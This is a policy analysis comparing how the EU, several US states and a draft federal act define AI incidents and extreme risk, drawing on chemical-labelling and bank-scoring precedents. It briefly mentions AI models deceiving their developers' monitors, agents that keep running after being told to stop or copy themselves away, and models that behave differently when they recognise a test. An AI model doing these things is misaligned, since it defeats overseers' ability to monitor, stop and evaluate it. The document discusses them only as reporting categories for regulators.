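The EU's code sets a five-day deadline for reporting the theft of model weights, but its glossary gives priority to the AI Act's definitions, which do not list theft as a harm. A company could therefore argue that a theft with no further harm is not a "serious incident". The regulator could reply that the weights are valuable property, although the company would still have its own copy. Recital 115 of the Act slightly favours the company because it discusses model theft under cybersecurity, separately from incident reports. Even so, a signatory would find it hard to justify not reporting an event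 that the code specifically covers.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June draft of the Great American AI Act does not require actual harm in its definition of a critical safety incident. The draft would therefore probably cover the theft, which would have to be reported to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But it leaves out the deception category. A model that tricked its developer's monitors but stayed on the company's servers might be reportable in California and not under the draft, so neither definition is stricter in every case.

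### Testing which incidents would be escalated

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether criteria for escalating incidents catch the events they are supposed to catch. Their April 2026 analysis drew on AI laws and on reporting rules in fields such as public health and finance. They reduced 27 possible factors to eight criteria, which an assessor considers in order:

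1. whether AI helped to cause the event, and how certain this is
2. whether an existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military systems
3. whether the model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone took its weights, or its developer lost control
4. whether the event shares a root cause with earlier ones, in which case the assessor treats them as a group
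5. what kind of harm occurred, and whether it was severe or catastrophic
6. whether containing it requires international coordination
7. whether it did irreversible damage that affects other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries

The assessor then escalates the incident for international coordination, issues an alert or discards it. Anything that meets the third criterion goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt, so the stolen weights would qualify. This is modelled on the World Health Organization's rule on smallpox, which requires countries to report any occurrence without waiting to see how many people fall ill.

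The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents, then varied the details to see when the result changed. Five incidents led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. A state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code led straight to escalation. An exposed database on Moltbook, from which security researchers took about 1.5 million access tokens, led to an alert as a near miss. The researchers discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

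The criteria worked best for single, severe events with a clear cause and were harder to apply to harms that build up gradually. At the peak of the Grok scandal, for example, users were making about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. One image might look like a minor incident, so the researchers had to group them before the case could be escalated.

Even then, the result is questionable. An incident must cause level 4 harm to be escalated for severity, but the Grok case and a case about psychological harm to chatbot users reached only level 3 in each category on the researchers' own scale. The researchers acknowledge that the scale has no way to combine moderate harms of different kinds, so escalating these two cases seems to have depended on judgment beyond the written criteria.

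Gomez and colleagues also argue that reporting should not wait for confirmed harm when the developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do next. They consider some of the EU's tests too vague to apply to a developer's data and some of California's thresholds too high. As a middle course, they point to the EU's rules for financial firms, which use several lower thresholds, such as disruption that affects 100,000 clients or lasts more than 24 hours.

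Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Companies can't report every case without overwhelming a regulator, but the problem would stay hidden if they reported none. The paper proposes agreeing on a normal rate and requiring a report when the actual rate moves well away from it. For example, a regulator could set the limit at 0.1% and require a report if the rate reached 0.12%. Companies would first have to measure the same symptoms in the same way, which they don't yet do.

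This evidence helps show where definitions can fail, but not how often they do. The researchers chose the ten incidents and tested their own framework on them, so their criticism of the EU and California rests mainly on reading the laws. They also misquote California's theft category as including property damage, which is not in the enacted text. Under the misquoted wording, a company might have to report stolen weights as a loss of property.

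### Why events are easier to define than risks

Regulators can check whether an incident happened, such as a patient dying or a file leaving a server. To agree that a model poses a catastrophic risk, they also need to agree on what could happen and how likely it is. This may explain why the OECD and the EU could use nearly the same definition of a serious incident, while the EU and California define extreme risk so differently.

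However, definitions of incidents still rely partly on forecasts. Two of California's four incident categories depend on its definition of catastrophic risk. Identifying a near miss also requires judging what might have happened, and reports of near misses may be the most valuable to share because they can reveal a problem before anyone gets hurt.

### What prevents governments from pooling reports

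Confidentiality is one obstacle to coordinating incident reporting between governments. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but the statute does not mention foreign regulators. The annual summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, which will make it hard to tell whether an incident also appears in another government's figures. But a detailed public report could show criminals how to repeat an attack, and companies may be more candid in private. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats anonymity for people who report incidents as one of seven basic design choices.

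Authorities can agree more easily on an incident's date or death toll than on its cause. Suppose a person dies after weeks of conversations with a chatbot. The EU and OECD definitions both include harm that AI causes "indirectly", but one investigator might blame the chatbot and another an existing illness. The OECD's form helps by separating a "direct cause" from a "contributing factor", but investigators may still disagree about which applies. An authority that records only confirmed causes will also report fewer incidents than one that includes suspected causes.

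Reports on similar events may also go to different authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the omnibus gives the EU's AI Office the incident reports from providers it supervises exclusively. This should bring more of the evidence together. But financial firms already report major technology failures under a separate EU law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the draft guidance would have them report an AI incident under the AI Act only if it involved fundamental rights. A trading system's failure and a biased loan decision at the same bank could therefore be recorded in different databases.

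The number of reports can differ from the number of incidents because the EU's code lets a company combine several similar incidents in one report if they happen within the reporting period. Ten incidents could therefore produce one report in the EU and ten in New York.

Some patterns would remain hidden even if developers shared all their data. Gomez and colleagues describe a cluster of influence campaigns that used AI to produce fake news and were linked to Russian military intelligence. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the connection using evidence that the AI companies did not have.

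## How one jurisdiction can accept compliance with another's rules

A government can spare developers duplicate work, without writing a law identical to another government's, by accepting compliance with that government's rule in place of its own. California, New York and Illinois each have an equivalence clause that allows this, but the clauses accept only federal rules, and no suitable federal rule exists yet.

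### How the state clauses work

Under each clause, a state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident-reporting requirements "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own. A developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but breaching it also breaches state law.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds that the clauses share this structure but differ in scope:

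| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| State duties that federal compliance can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, safety frameworks and audits |
| Agency's role | May designate a federal rule | May designate a federal rule | Must designate qualifying federal rules |
| What the federal rule needs besides incident reporting | An aim of addressing catastrophic risk | An aim of addressing catastrophic risk | A substantially equivalent approach to catastrophic risk, and independent audits |
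| Copies of federal reports for the state | Not required | Required at the same time | Not required |

The Illinois clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, may reach even further than the table suggests. It treats the developer as compliant with the whole act, which also requires large developers to file a yearly statement about their ownership and offices. But the clause applies only "to the extent" that the developer meets the federal rule, so Illinois could argue that duties with no federal counterpart still apply.

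Only the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer that follows a federal rule to send the state a copy of its reports when it sends them to federal authorities. California has no such requirement, and its annual summary covers only incidents that its Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. California's figures could therefore omit an incident that a developer reported only to federal authorities.

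The clauses can also make voluntary guidance binding. A developer can normally ignore a federal guidance document without penalty. But if a state designates the document and the developer chooses to follow it, failing to meet it breaches state law. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the penalty can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty section names only large frontier developers, so it is less clear what would happen to a start-up that broke its commitment.

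None of the clauses appears to have been used. In May 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offered developers a portal for incident reports but mentioned no federal alternative. In September, Morrison Foerster still described designation as a future step. The New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 1, 2027.

### Deciding whether two rules are equivalent

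None of the three laws defines "substantially equivalent", and the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act shows how hard equivalence could be to judge. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would require developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

If Congress enacted the draft without its clause displacing state laws, New York and Illinois would probably have to reject its reporting rule, because it allows more time than their 72-hour deadline. The draft would also require large developers to retain a licensed auditor every six months, while Illinois requires an audit only once a year. But Illinois would still be unable to accept the federal audits, because a federal rule must meet every condition in the Illinois clause, including the reporting deadline.

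California's deadlines match those in the draft, so its decision would depend on what each law counts as an incident. The draft requires extra reports about stolen model weights but none about models that deceive their developers. The Office of Emergency Services would have to decide whether the extra reports made up for the missing ones.

An equivalence finding therefore needs the two laws to share definitions. If both defined a critical safety incident in the same way, the Office could compare their deadlines and reporting forms to see which law was stricter. When the definitions differ, each law can be stricter than the other about some events, and the Office must judge which reports the state can do without.

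Coverage is less of an obstacle. The draft would exempt developers with gross revenue of $50 million or less, but the state clauses also allow a developer to comply by meeting the standards in a designated federal rule. A start-up with $40 million in revenue could apparently meet California's requirements by following the federal rule voluntarily.

### Federal preemption

Congress could also displace state laws altogether, which is called preemption. With an equivalence clause, the state decides whether the federal rule is good enough and can punish a developer for breaking that rule. Preemption takes both powers away from the state, even if the federal rule is weaker. Under its own terms, California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

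The June draft would preempt only state laws that "specifically" regulate the development of AI models, and would do so for three years. States could keep their general laws and their rules on how companies offer and use AI after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the draft to most affect the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois.

However, the line between development and deployment is hard to draw. A safety framework that governs how a company trains and tests a model clearly concerns development, while an incident report about an AI agent that has injured a hospital patient arguably concerns use after deployment. A state might therefore lose its rules on safety frameworks but keep some of its reporting requirements. The draft would also let state attorneys general ask courts to stop violations of the federal rules.

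Congress has been reluctant to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a much broader ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. The three-year version was still only a discussion draft when the Future of Privacy Forum analysed it. The sponsors' narrower FRONTIER Act is still waiting for a committee vote. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, he said that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", according to the Daily Herald.

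Even if a federal law did not mention preemption, a court could decide that it displaced a state law that conflicted with it or obstructed its purpose. Morrison Foerster argues that the equivalence clauses make this less likely, because a developer can satisfy the state by following the federal rule. The argument is persuasive only if states designate the federal rule, which California and New York may do but don't have to. If they refuse, the developer still has to follow two sets of requirements.

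California could also adopt a federal definition without being preempted, through its annual review of which models and developers SB 53 covers. The review's recommendations must align with any federal definition, so far as that is consistent with SB 53's purposes, but the legislature would have to agree to them. The review does not cover "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident", the terms that caused the difficulty with the June draft.

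### Accepting European rules

An Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, shows what an equivalence clause for foreign rules could look like. It is separate from the law that Illinois enacted. The bill would protect a developer from liability for "critical harm" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if the developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harm means 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in one of the ways the bill lists.

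A developer that already had a similar protocol could qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, the article on codes of practice. It could also qualify by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency or by complying with another state's similar framework.

Under this bill, no agency would have to compare the Illinois and EU definitions, because the legislature would already have decided that the European requirements were sufficient. This is simpler than the enacted clause but riskier. If the EU changed its code, Illinois would apparently have to accept the new version. The bill also requires only that a developer agree to be bound, so a company that signed the code and then neglected part of it might still claim protection.

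The bill would give the Code of Practice a legal effect in Illinois that it lacks in the EU, where following the code creates no presumption of compliance. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, do create one. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a provider following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

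A company anywhere in the world can use a harmonised standard to sell in the EU, but other countries do not have to recognise that standard. A vendor in Seoul could follow one to show that its hiring software met the AI Act, for example, but the Korean ministry would not have to accept the same evidence. The standards will also depend on the AI Act's definitions, so a standard on managing risks to fundamental rights could satisfy the EU and still leave out something that Vietnam's law covers, such as damage to national interests.

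### International standards and crosswalks

Standards from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, depend less on any one country's law. California, New York and Illinois all require a large developer's safety framework to describe how it incorporates national and international standards. A company could cite the same ISO standard in all three states, but none of the states has to accept it as proof of compliance.

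An ISO certificate may also not cover everything a regulator needs to know. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) discusses ISO 27001, an information security standard that helped companies put the EU's data-protection law into practice. The standard covers how an organisation manages security, but AI rules must also deal with how a model behaves, and a model can respond differently to a prompt that nobody tried during certification. A company with excellent procedures could therefore still release a model that helps someone make a nerve agent.

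Crosswalks show how such documents relate to one another. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law compared several AI frameworks using the four functions of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (govern, map, measure and manage). These functions are broad enough to fit almost any framework, which helps compliance teams find overlapping work. But California's assessment of catastrophic risk and the EU's assessment of systemic risk would probably both come under "measure", although only the EU's has to consider mass manipulation.

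A more detailed crosswalk could record that difference but not remove it. A crosswalk can be accurate even if two frameworks have no definitions in common, because "no equivalent" is a valid entry in the table. But a regulator deciding whether to accept compliance with another framework would treat that entry as a reason to refuse.

### Recognising another country's tests

Mutual recognition has a long history in trade. The United States and the EU signed an agreement in 1998 that covered telecoms equipment, medicines and several other products. An approved American laboratory can test telecoms equipment against EU requirements, and European authorities accept the result. The two sides can keep different rules because the laboratory applies the rules of the market where the equipment will be sold.

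The EU and the US recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories. The US Food and Drug Administration assessed the EU countries' inspectorates one by one and did not recognise all of them until July 2019, 21 years after the agreement. Each side still decides for itself whether to approve a medicine.

AI regulators could similarly accept each other's evidence but judge for themselves what risk is acceptable. Suppose an approved laboratory in London gives a model 100 problems that come up when people grow dangerous viruses, and the model solves 70. Regulators in Brussels and Seoul could both rely on that result, even if only one of them considered the score unacceptable.

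Two jurisdictions could accept the same laboratory's test results without sharing a definition of catastrophic risk, but they would need to agree on exactly what the laboratory had tested. A model's score could change if it had internet access, ten attempts at each problem or no safeguards. The laboratory would also have to identify the version of the model, because the developer may update it a week later. AI models change faster than medicines factories and, unlike a factory, some appear to behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

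For now, regulators have few foreign tests to recognise. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may come closest. According to the Illinois General Assembly, the auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

A regulator in another country could use that evidence, but it could not rely on the auditor's conclusion alone. The Illinois auditor decides whether a developer has substantially complied with Illinois law, and a European regulator would need to know about risks that the Illinois law does not cover. The redactions might also remove the details the regulator most needed.

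### Machine-readable risk descriptions

Wasi and colleagues propose a standard format for the evidence. Each AI system would have a "risk manifest", a structured file that software can read and compare, with fields for its purpose, data sources, performance, known limitations and security. They compare it to a nutrition label. A regulator could load the file into its own software instead of searching a 200-page document for the same facts.

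The closest precedent is the software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. It spread without a treaty, largely because the US government began to require it from suppliers. The paper expresses hope that government purchasing could spread risk manifests too.

The paper's example is a file describing a tool that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. It gives two fairness scores, the carbon emissions from training and a warning that nobody has validated the tool for children. It also records the tool as "high_risk" under the EU's AI Act and as "MANAGE" under NIST's framework. A computer can read both entries, but they are not equivalent, because "high-risk" is a legal category that carries duties, while "manage" is one of four activities that NIST recommends for AI systems in general.

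The manifest would leave each country to set its own legal thresholds. For instance, hiring software might select applicants from one group at 87% of the rate of another, a disparate impact ratio of 0.87. American regulators have long used 0.8 as a rough warning line, so this result would normally pass, but another country could set its line at 0.9 and reject the same software.

The two countries still need to measure the same thing. The proposal requires developers to report at least one overall fairness measure and one that compares groups, but it lets them choose the measures and asks them to explain their choice. Two vendors could therefore both submit valid manifests without giving a regulator comparable figures. Wasi and colleagues accept that countries may use incompatible definitions of fairness, and propose to standardise only the reporting.

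Developers might also report misleading results. A digital signature proves only that nobody has altered a manifest, so a developer could still sign results from an unfair test. The paper therefore proposes that independent auditors rerun evaluations on the same data, and that regulators be able to withdraw a certificate if a system performs worse in use than its manifest indicated.

The proposal suits high-risk systems better than frontier models. Its three main groups of measures cover bias, energy use and the origin of data. The manifest can include threat models and possible misuse, but it has no standard measure of whether a model can help with a biological weapon or escape its developer's control. Adding one would require governments to agree on shared definitions of these risks, which they have not yet done.

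Illinois has adopted a small part of the idea. Large developers there will have to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in a machine-readable format. But the act doesn't specify a common set of fields, so software written to read one company's summary might not work on another's.

### What maps of AI law can show

Researchers have also built tools for comparing the laws. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) argues that a good taxonomy gives governments a common vocabulary that can survive political change. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, has proposed three tools for this purpose, called the AI Governance Stack, the AI Governance Map, and Anchors and Hooks. The description of Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* says the landscape is also expanding rapidly.

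The largest of these efforts sorts documents by subject. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to match more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, to lists of risks, actors and industries. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now uses language models to classify the documents. Its 2026 findings used a snapshot from March 23, before Illinois enacted its frontier law.

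CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* shows that governments address some risks much more than others. The least covered include the welfare and rights of AI systems and the risks that arise when several AI agents interact. If few countries have rules on interacting agents, there is little fragmentation to reconcile, and governments could still agree on a definition before they legislate separately.

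Counting entries in such a tool can make the law look more fragmented than it is. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* lists the act as a "testing requirement" under design and testing standards, and a separate entry lists it as "cybersecurity regulation" under data governance. Separate entries help readers interested in only one subject, but anyone counting them would count this law at least twice.

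Maps can also hide differences between rules. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice would both appear under a heading such as "weapons", although only California's law has a harm threshold. A company could use the map to find both documents, but it would have to read their definitions to learn whether one assessment could satisfy both. Even if one could, the shared category would not oblige either regulator to accept it.

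## What a harmonised definition would have to specify

Before relying on a foreign assessment of a model, a regulator needs to know that it would have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. To make that likely, a harmonised definition of extreme risk would have to settle seven things:

- the unit of harm, and the period over which to count it
- the pathways that qualify
- how much the model must contribute to the harm
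- the reference point for that contribution, meaning what people could do without the model
- evidence that laboratories in different countries can reproduce
- a body that updates the text
- translations with equal legal force

None of the laws on extreme risk settles all seven. Governments have dealt with some of the seven elsewhere, in a shared definition of an AI system, a system for classifying dangerous chemicals and a method for scoring banks.

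### Counting the harm

Two countries that copied California's harm thresholds could still count harm differently. One might treat a night in hospital as a serious injury, while the other included only permanent disabilities. Inflation would also matter, because if prices rise 3% a year, $1 billion in 2040 will be worth about $660 million in today's money. A shared definition would therefore need to describe serious injury and specify a base year for prices and an official exchange rate.

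A harmonised definition would also need a counting period, because "single incident" has no agreed meaning. One option is to add up all the harm from the same plan or fault within twelve months. Twenty small nerve-agent attacks by one group would then count together, but unrelated attacks years apart would not.

Naming the pathways keeps ordinary accidents out of the definition, but each pathway needs its own criteria. Two regulators could both list "loss of control" and still disagree about whether an agent that kept running for an hour after being told to stop counts. The criteria might include how long people were unable to stop the model and whether it copied itself to computers its developer did not control.

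### The model's contribution

Existing laws describe causation in words such as "materially contribute" and "indirectly", which courts in different countries could interpret differently. A measurable version would compare how often people succeed at a dangerous task with and without the model:

added risk = chance of success with the model − chance of success without it

The definition has to specify whether a model's effect is the difference or the ratio between success rates with and without it. If 5% of amateurs succeed without the model and 15% succeed with it, the model adds 10 percentage points and triples their chance of success. A model that raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.3% would also triple it, but would add only 0.2 percentage points.

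The result also depends on what "without the model" includes. If the comparison group can use a rival's chatbot that gives the same help, the added risk falls to zero. A group with textbooks, search engines and ordinary software, but no general-purpose AI, avoids this problem and provides a baseline that doesn't change whenever a competitor releases a model. But this comparison becomes artificial as AI spreads into search engines and other everyday tools.

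### The OECD's definition of an AI system

Governments have already shared one AI definition widely. The OECD defined an "AI system" in 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. In its explanation of the update, the OECD gave a reason for each main change:

| 2019 wording | 2023 wording | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Human-defined objectives" | "Explicit or implicit objectives" | A system can acquire objectives during training |
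| Predictions, recommendations or decisions | Adds "content" | To make clear that generative AI is included |
| "Real or virtual environments" | "Physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems vary in autonomy and in "adaptiveness after deployment" | The old wording could suggest that one system's autonomy changes over time |

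The EU adopted most of the OECD's new text in Article 3(1) of the AI Act but kept "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because it could be misread. The EU also narrowed the definition's scope. Under Recital 12 of the Act, the term should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", so software that calculates a pension from rules that officials wrote is not AI in the EU. The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, and its explanation lists rules among the inputs from which a system can infer its output.

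Even identical wording would need interpretation. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that "machine-based" includes quantum computers and biological systems that provide computing capacity. Another government could adopt the same word without accepting that reading.

Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic records and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found that most official definitions descend from the OECD's work, which drew on a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The EU also influenced the OECD, which revised its text with the EU's unfinished law in mind. The timing helped because the law was not yet final, whereas a harmonised definition of extreme risk would arrive after the EU and several American states had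 passed their own.

When regulations copy a definition, they also copy its ambiguities. The OECD described an AI model in 2022 as a representation of a system's environment, and in 2024 as a core component that turns inputs into outputs. Sun and colleagues argue that this change blurred the line between a model and the system built around it, although the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface.

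The distinction has already mattered in China, where a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because parts of the system other than the model had elicited the material.

A definition of extreme risk would have to account for a model's safeguards as well as its parameters. If a company removes a filter that blocks questions about toxins, the system becomes more dangerous even though the model's parameters stay the same. A laboratory therefore has to report whether it tested the model with or without its safeguards.

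### Shared blocks for chemicals

The UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS) for chemicals is a closer precedent for classifying danger. Before it existed, one country could classify a product as flammable or toxic while another did not. *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, explains that the system divides dangers into hazard classes, such as flammable liquids, and most classes into categories of severity. A manufacturer compares test data with the criteria for each category, then uses the matching label.

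Countries can adopt the system in blocks. A government chooses which hazard classes to include, but it must use the shared criteria for each class it chooses. It must also include the most severe category in each class, and it can leave out categories only from the least severe end. For example, American workplace rules include all four categories of flammable liquid, while the EU's include only the first three. A liquid with a flash point (the lowest temperature at which its vapour can ignite) of 80°C is therefore classified as flammable in the United States but not in the EU. Because both use the same scale, each can see exactly why their classifications differ.

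The GHS classifies a chemical's intrinsic hazards and leaves risk assessment and safety measures to national authorities. A shared definition of AI risk could likewise cover only hazards.

The system also reduces translation problems by giving each warning a code, so H300 means "Fatal if swallowed" in every language. AI law has similar problems with its basic terms. The Chinese *anquan* and the German *Sicherheit* can each mean "safety" or "security", so a text on "AI safety" might appear to cover the theft of a model in one language but not in another. Codes would help label the pathways, but governments would still have to agree on translations of the criteria and give each version equal legal force.

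A UN sub-committee of 36 members, including the United States, China, India and Russia, maintains the GHS and publishes amendments every two years (García Couto, 2025, *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*). The OECD handles health and environmental hazards, the International Labour Organization handles labels and safety information, and a separate UN committee handles physical hazards. An AI body could divide its work similarly, with different experts for biology, cybersecurity and loss of control.

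But regular updates don't guarantee that countries use the same version. In May 2024, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, aligned its rules mainly with the seventh edition, although the tenth had come out the year before. The EU has also added hazard classes, including one for chemicals that disrupt hormones. Labels for these classes have no equivalent pictograms because the rules are purely European, according to *Addition of New Hazard Classes to the CLP Regulation*, a page from Germany's workplace-safety institute, BAuA. In January 2023, a UN working group began discussing whether to include these hazards.

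Some critics think this flexibility has produced a "fractured rather than a harmonized system", according to a poster from SCHC (2017), a society for specialists in chemical hazards. They cite different editions, conflicting interpretations and countries that rejected some features. This is a fair criticism of the labels, but the blocks still make it possible to identify each difference. Coverage is a bigger weakness. The GHS is voluntary, and UNITAR's guide cites a 2019 UN assessment that more than 120 countries had not put it into operation.

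The system was also slow to create. Governments called for it at the Earth Summit in 1992 and hoped to have it by 2000, but the sub-committee adopted it only in December 2002. Its drafters could build on existing systems in the United States, Canada and the EU, along with the UN's rules for transporting dangerous goods. AI has fewer settled tests to build on, and the technology changes a great deal in ten years.

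### Common scores for banks

Bank supervisors needed to identify the banks whose failure would damage the whole world economy. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a scoring method with thirteen indicators, such as payments activity and money owed to other financial firms. The indicators belong to five equally weighted categories: size, cross-border activity, interconnectedness, complexity and how hard the bank would be to replace. For each indicator, supervisors calculate the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks:

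indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample

A bank might account for 3% of the sample's size, 2% of its cross-border activity, 1% of its interconnectedness, 1% of its difficulty of replacement and 0.5% of its complexity. Its category scores would be 300, 200, 100, 100 and 50, which average 150. Because the cutoff is 130, the bank would go on the list and have to hold extra capital. The Financial Stability Board's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks (G-SIBs)* (2025) contains 29 banks.

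The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would cause, not how likely the bank is to fail. Separating the two would help with AI as well, because experts who agree that an engineered virus could kill thousands may disagree widely about the chance that someone will make one.

National supervisors can propose changes to a bank's score, but only in exceptional cases and with evidence that others can verify. The bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to lower the bank's capital requirement than to raise it, while foreign authorities need a stronger justification to raise it. This rule would suit AI, because a government may be tempted to be lenient with its own leading developer.

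The Basel Committee has a separate framework for banks that matter mainly within one country, which gives national regulators some leeway, according to GlobalCapital's *Basel takes flexible approach for D-SIBs*. An AI regulator might similarly classify a modest model as systemic if most of the country's hospitals depended on it.

The bank-scoring formula itself would transfer badly to AI, which needs an absolute scale. The formula uses shares of a total, so doubling every bank's activity would leave all the scores unchanged. Similarly, if every AI model became twice as good at helping with biological weapons, a relative score would not change, even though the danger would have grown.

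Banks also report amounts of money, which supervisors convert into euros at published exchange rates, but AI developers have no equivalent set of standard figures. The Basel Committee has replaced its three-yearly review of the method with regular monitoring, and will consider changes only if the monitoring reveals material problems. That is reasonable for a mature industry, but an AI test can become useless within a year.

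### Evidence that others can reproduce

Tests of AI models are less dependable than flash point tests, in which laboratories in two countries can expect nearly the same result for the same liquid. One reason is that some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

Chance adds more uncertainty. If a model can solve 70% of a certain kind of problem, two laboratories that each test it on a different set of 100 problems could score it at 65% and 75% by chance. With 1,000 problems each, their scores would usually be within four points of each other.

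Trials with people are harder still. A laboratory needs about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 15%, using the usual statistical standard, and about 7,700 in each group to detect an increase from 1% to 1.5%. Even half a percentage point could matter for a possible pandemic, but a laboratory is unlikely to recruit 15,000 people. Regulators would have to rely on easier substitute tasks, such as growing a harmless virus, and judge how much the results reveal about the real danger.

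A definition can limit these problems but not remove them. It could specify the conditions of a test and set an expiry date for the results. It could also count a low score as inconclusive, instead of as a pass, if a laboratory has good evidence that the model recognised the test.

The detailed test methods should be in an annex that experts can revise more often than the definition. This gives the experts considerable influence. Wasi and colleagues warn that established companies can capture technical standards and turn them into trade barriers, so large developers should not control the annex.

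### A sample layered definition

The precedents suggest a layered definition, in which governments would share a core, add to it openly where they wished, and keep legal duties outside it. The version below is an illustration with arbitrary figures, and no government has proposed it.

| | Shared core | Left to each jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Pathways | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on essential services; loss of control | Additions, such as manipulation or discrimination |
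| Counting | All harm from one plan or fault within 12 months, in any country | Separate totals for national statistics |
| Contribution | At least 10 percentage points of added success on agreed test tasks | A lower figure |
| Reference point | The same people with search engines and ordinary software, but no general-purpose AI | Nothing |
| Evidence | Matching results from two approved laboratories in different countries, with and without safeguards | Further tests |
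| Duties | None | Models covered, reports, audits, deadlines and penalties |

The 10-point test works for weapons and for cyberattacks that people carry out with a model's help. When a model acts by itself, as in a loss of control, there is no user to compare, so the core would instead require evidence that the harm depended on the model's own actions.

Severity would have four bands:

| Band | People killed or seriously injured | Or property damage, at 2026 prices |
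|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5,000 | More than $100 billion |
| 2 | More than 500 | More than $10 billion |
| 3 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| 4 | More than 5 | More than $100 million |

As with chemicals, every jurisdiction would have to include band 1 and could not leave gaps between the bands it adopts. California could keep its present thresholds by adopting bands 1 to 3, while the EU, which has no numerical threshold, might choose all four. Each could still set its own compute threshold for which models are covered.

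### Testing the sample on a biological weapon

Suppose laboratories in London and Seoul test whether a new model helps biology students grow a harmless virus. In London, 6% of students succeed without AI and 21% with the model, so the added risk is 15 points. The Seoul laboratory finds 13 points. Both results exceed the 10-point threshold, and biological weapons are a core pathway.

But with 140 students in each group, the true figure in London could be anywhere from about 7 to 23 points. The definition would also have to specify whether only the best estimate or the whole range must be above 10.

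The laboratories also have to choose a severity band. Experts in London expect the most plausible attack to kill or seriously injure 2,000 people, which is band 2. Experts in Seoul expect 300, which is band 3, because they assume hospitals will isolate patients sooner. If the developer is Korean, a rule borrowed from the banks would require Seoul to have stronger evidence than London to justify the less severe band.

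The risk meets the definitions in both California and the EU whichever estimate is right. The developer could give both regulators the same test results and classification, then carry out different duties in each place. If the developer's filters reduced the students' success rate to 7%, a regulator might allow the filtered product to be sold but still require the developer to protect the model's parameters from theft. The filters would matter much less if the developer planned to let anyone download the model, because users could remove them.

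### Testing the sample on election manipulation

In the second case, a political group uses a model to send two million voters false messages that their polling stations have closed. Manipulation is not a core pathway, so this is not an extreme risk under the core, even if the messages change the election result.

The EU could add manipulation as a separate pathway. That pathway would need a different unit of harm, such as the number of voters deceived, and a different reference point, such as the same campaign with human-written messages. If 2% of 2 million recipients believed the human-written messages and 5% believed the model's, the model's messages would have deceived an extra 60,000 people.

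The four criteria that Hacker and colleagues propose for systemic risk could help explain why this deception matters. It is large in scale, and the damage is collective because a false result harms people who never received a message. The damage may also be hard to reverse once the winner has taken office. But the criteria don't determine whether 60,000 voters is enough, so the EU would have to choose a number.

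This result would be harder to reproduce in other countries than the result of the virus trial. A message that fools 5% of voters in Poland might fool hardly anyone in a country where most people vote by post.

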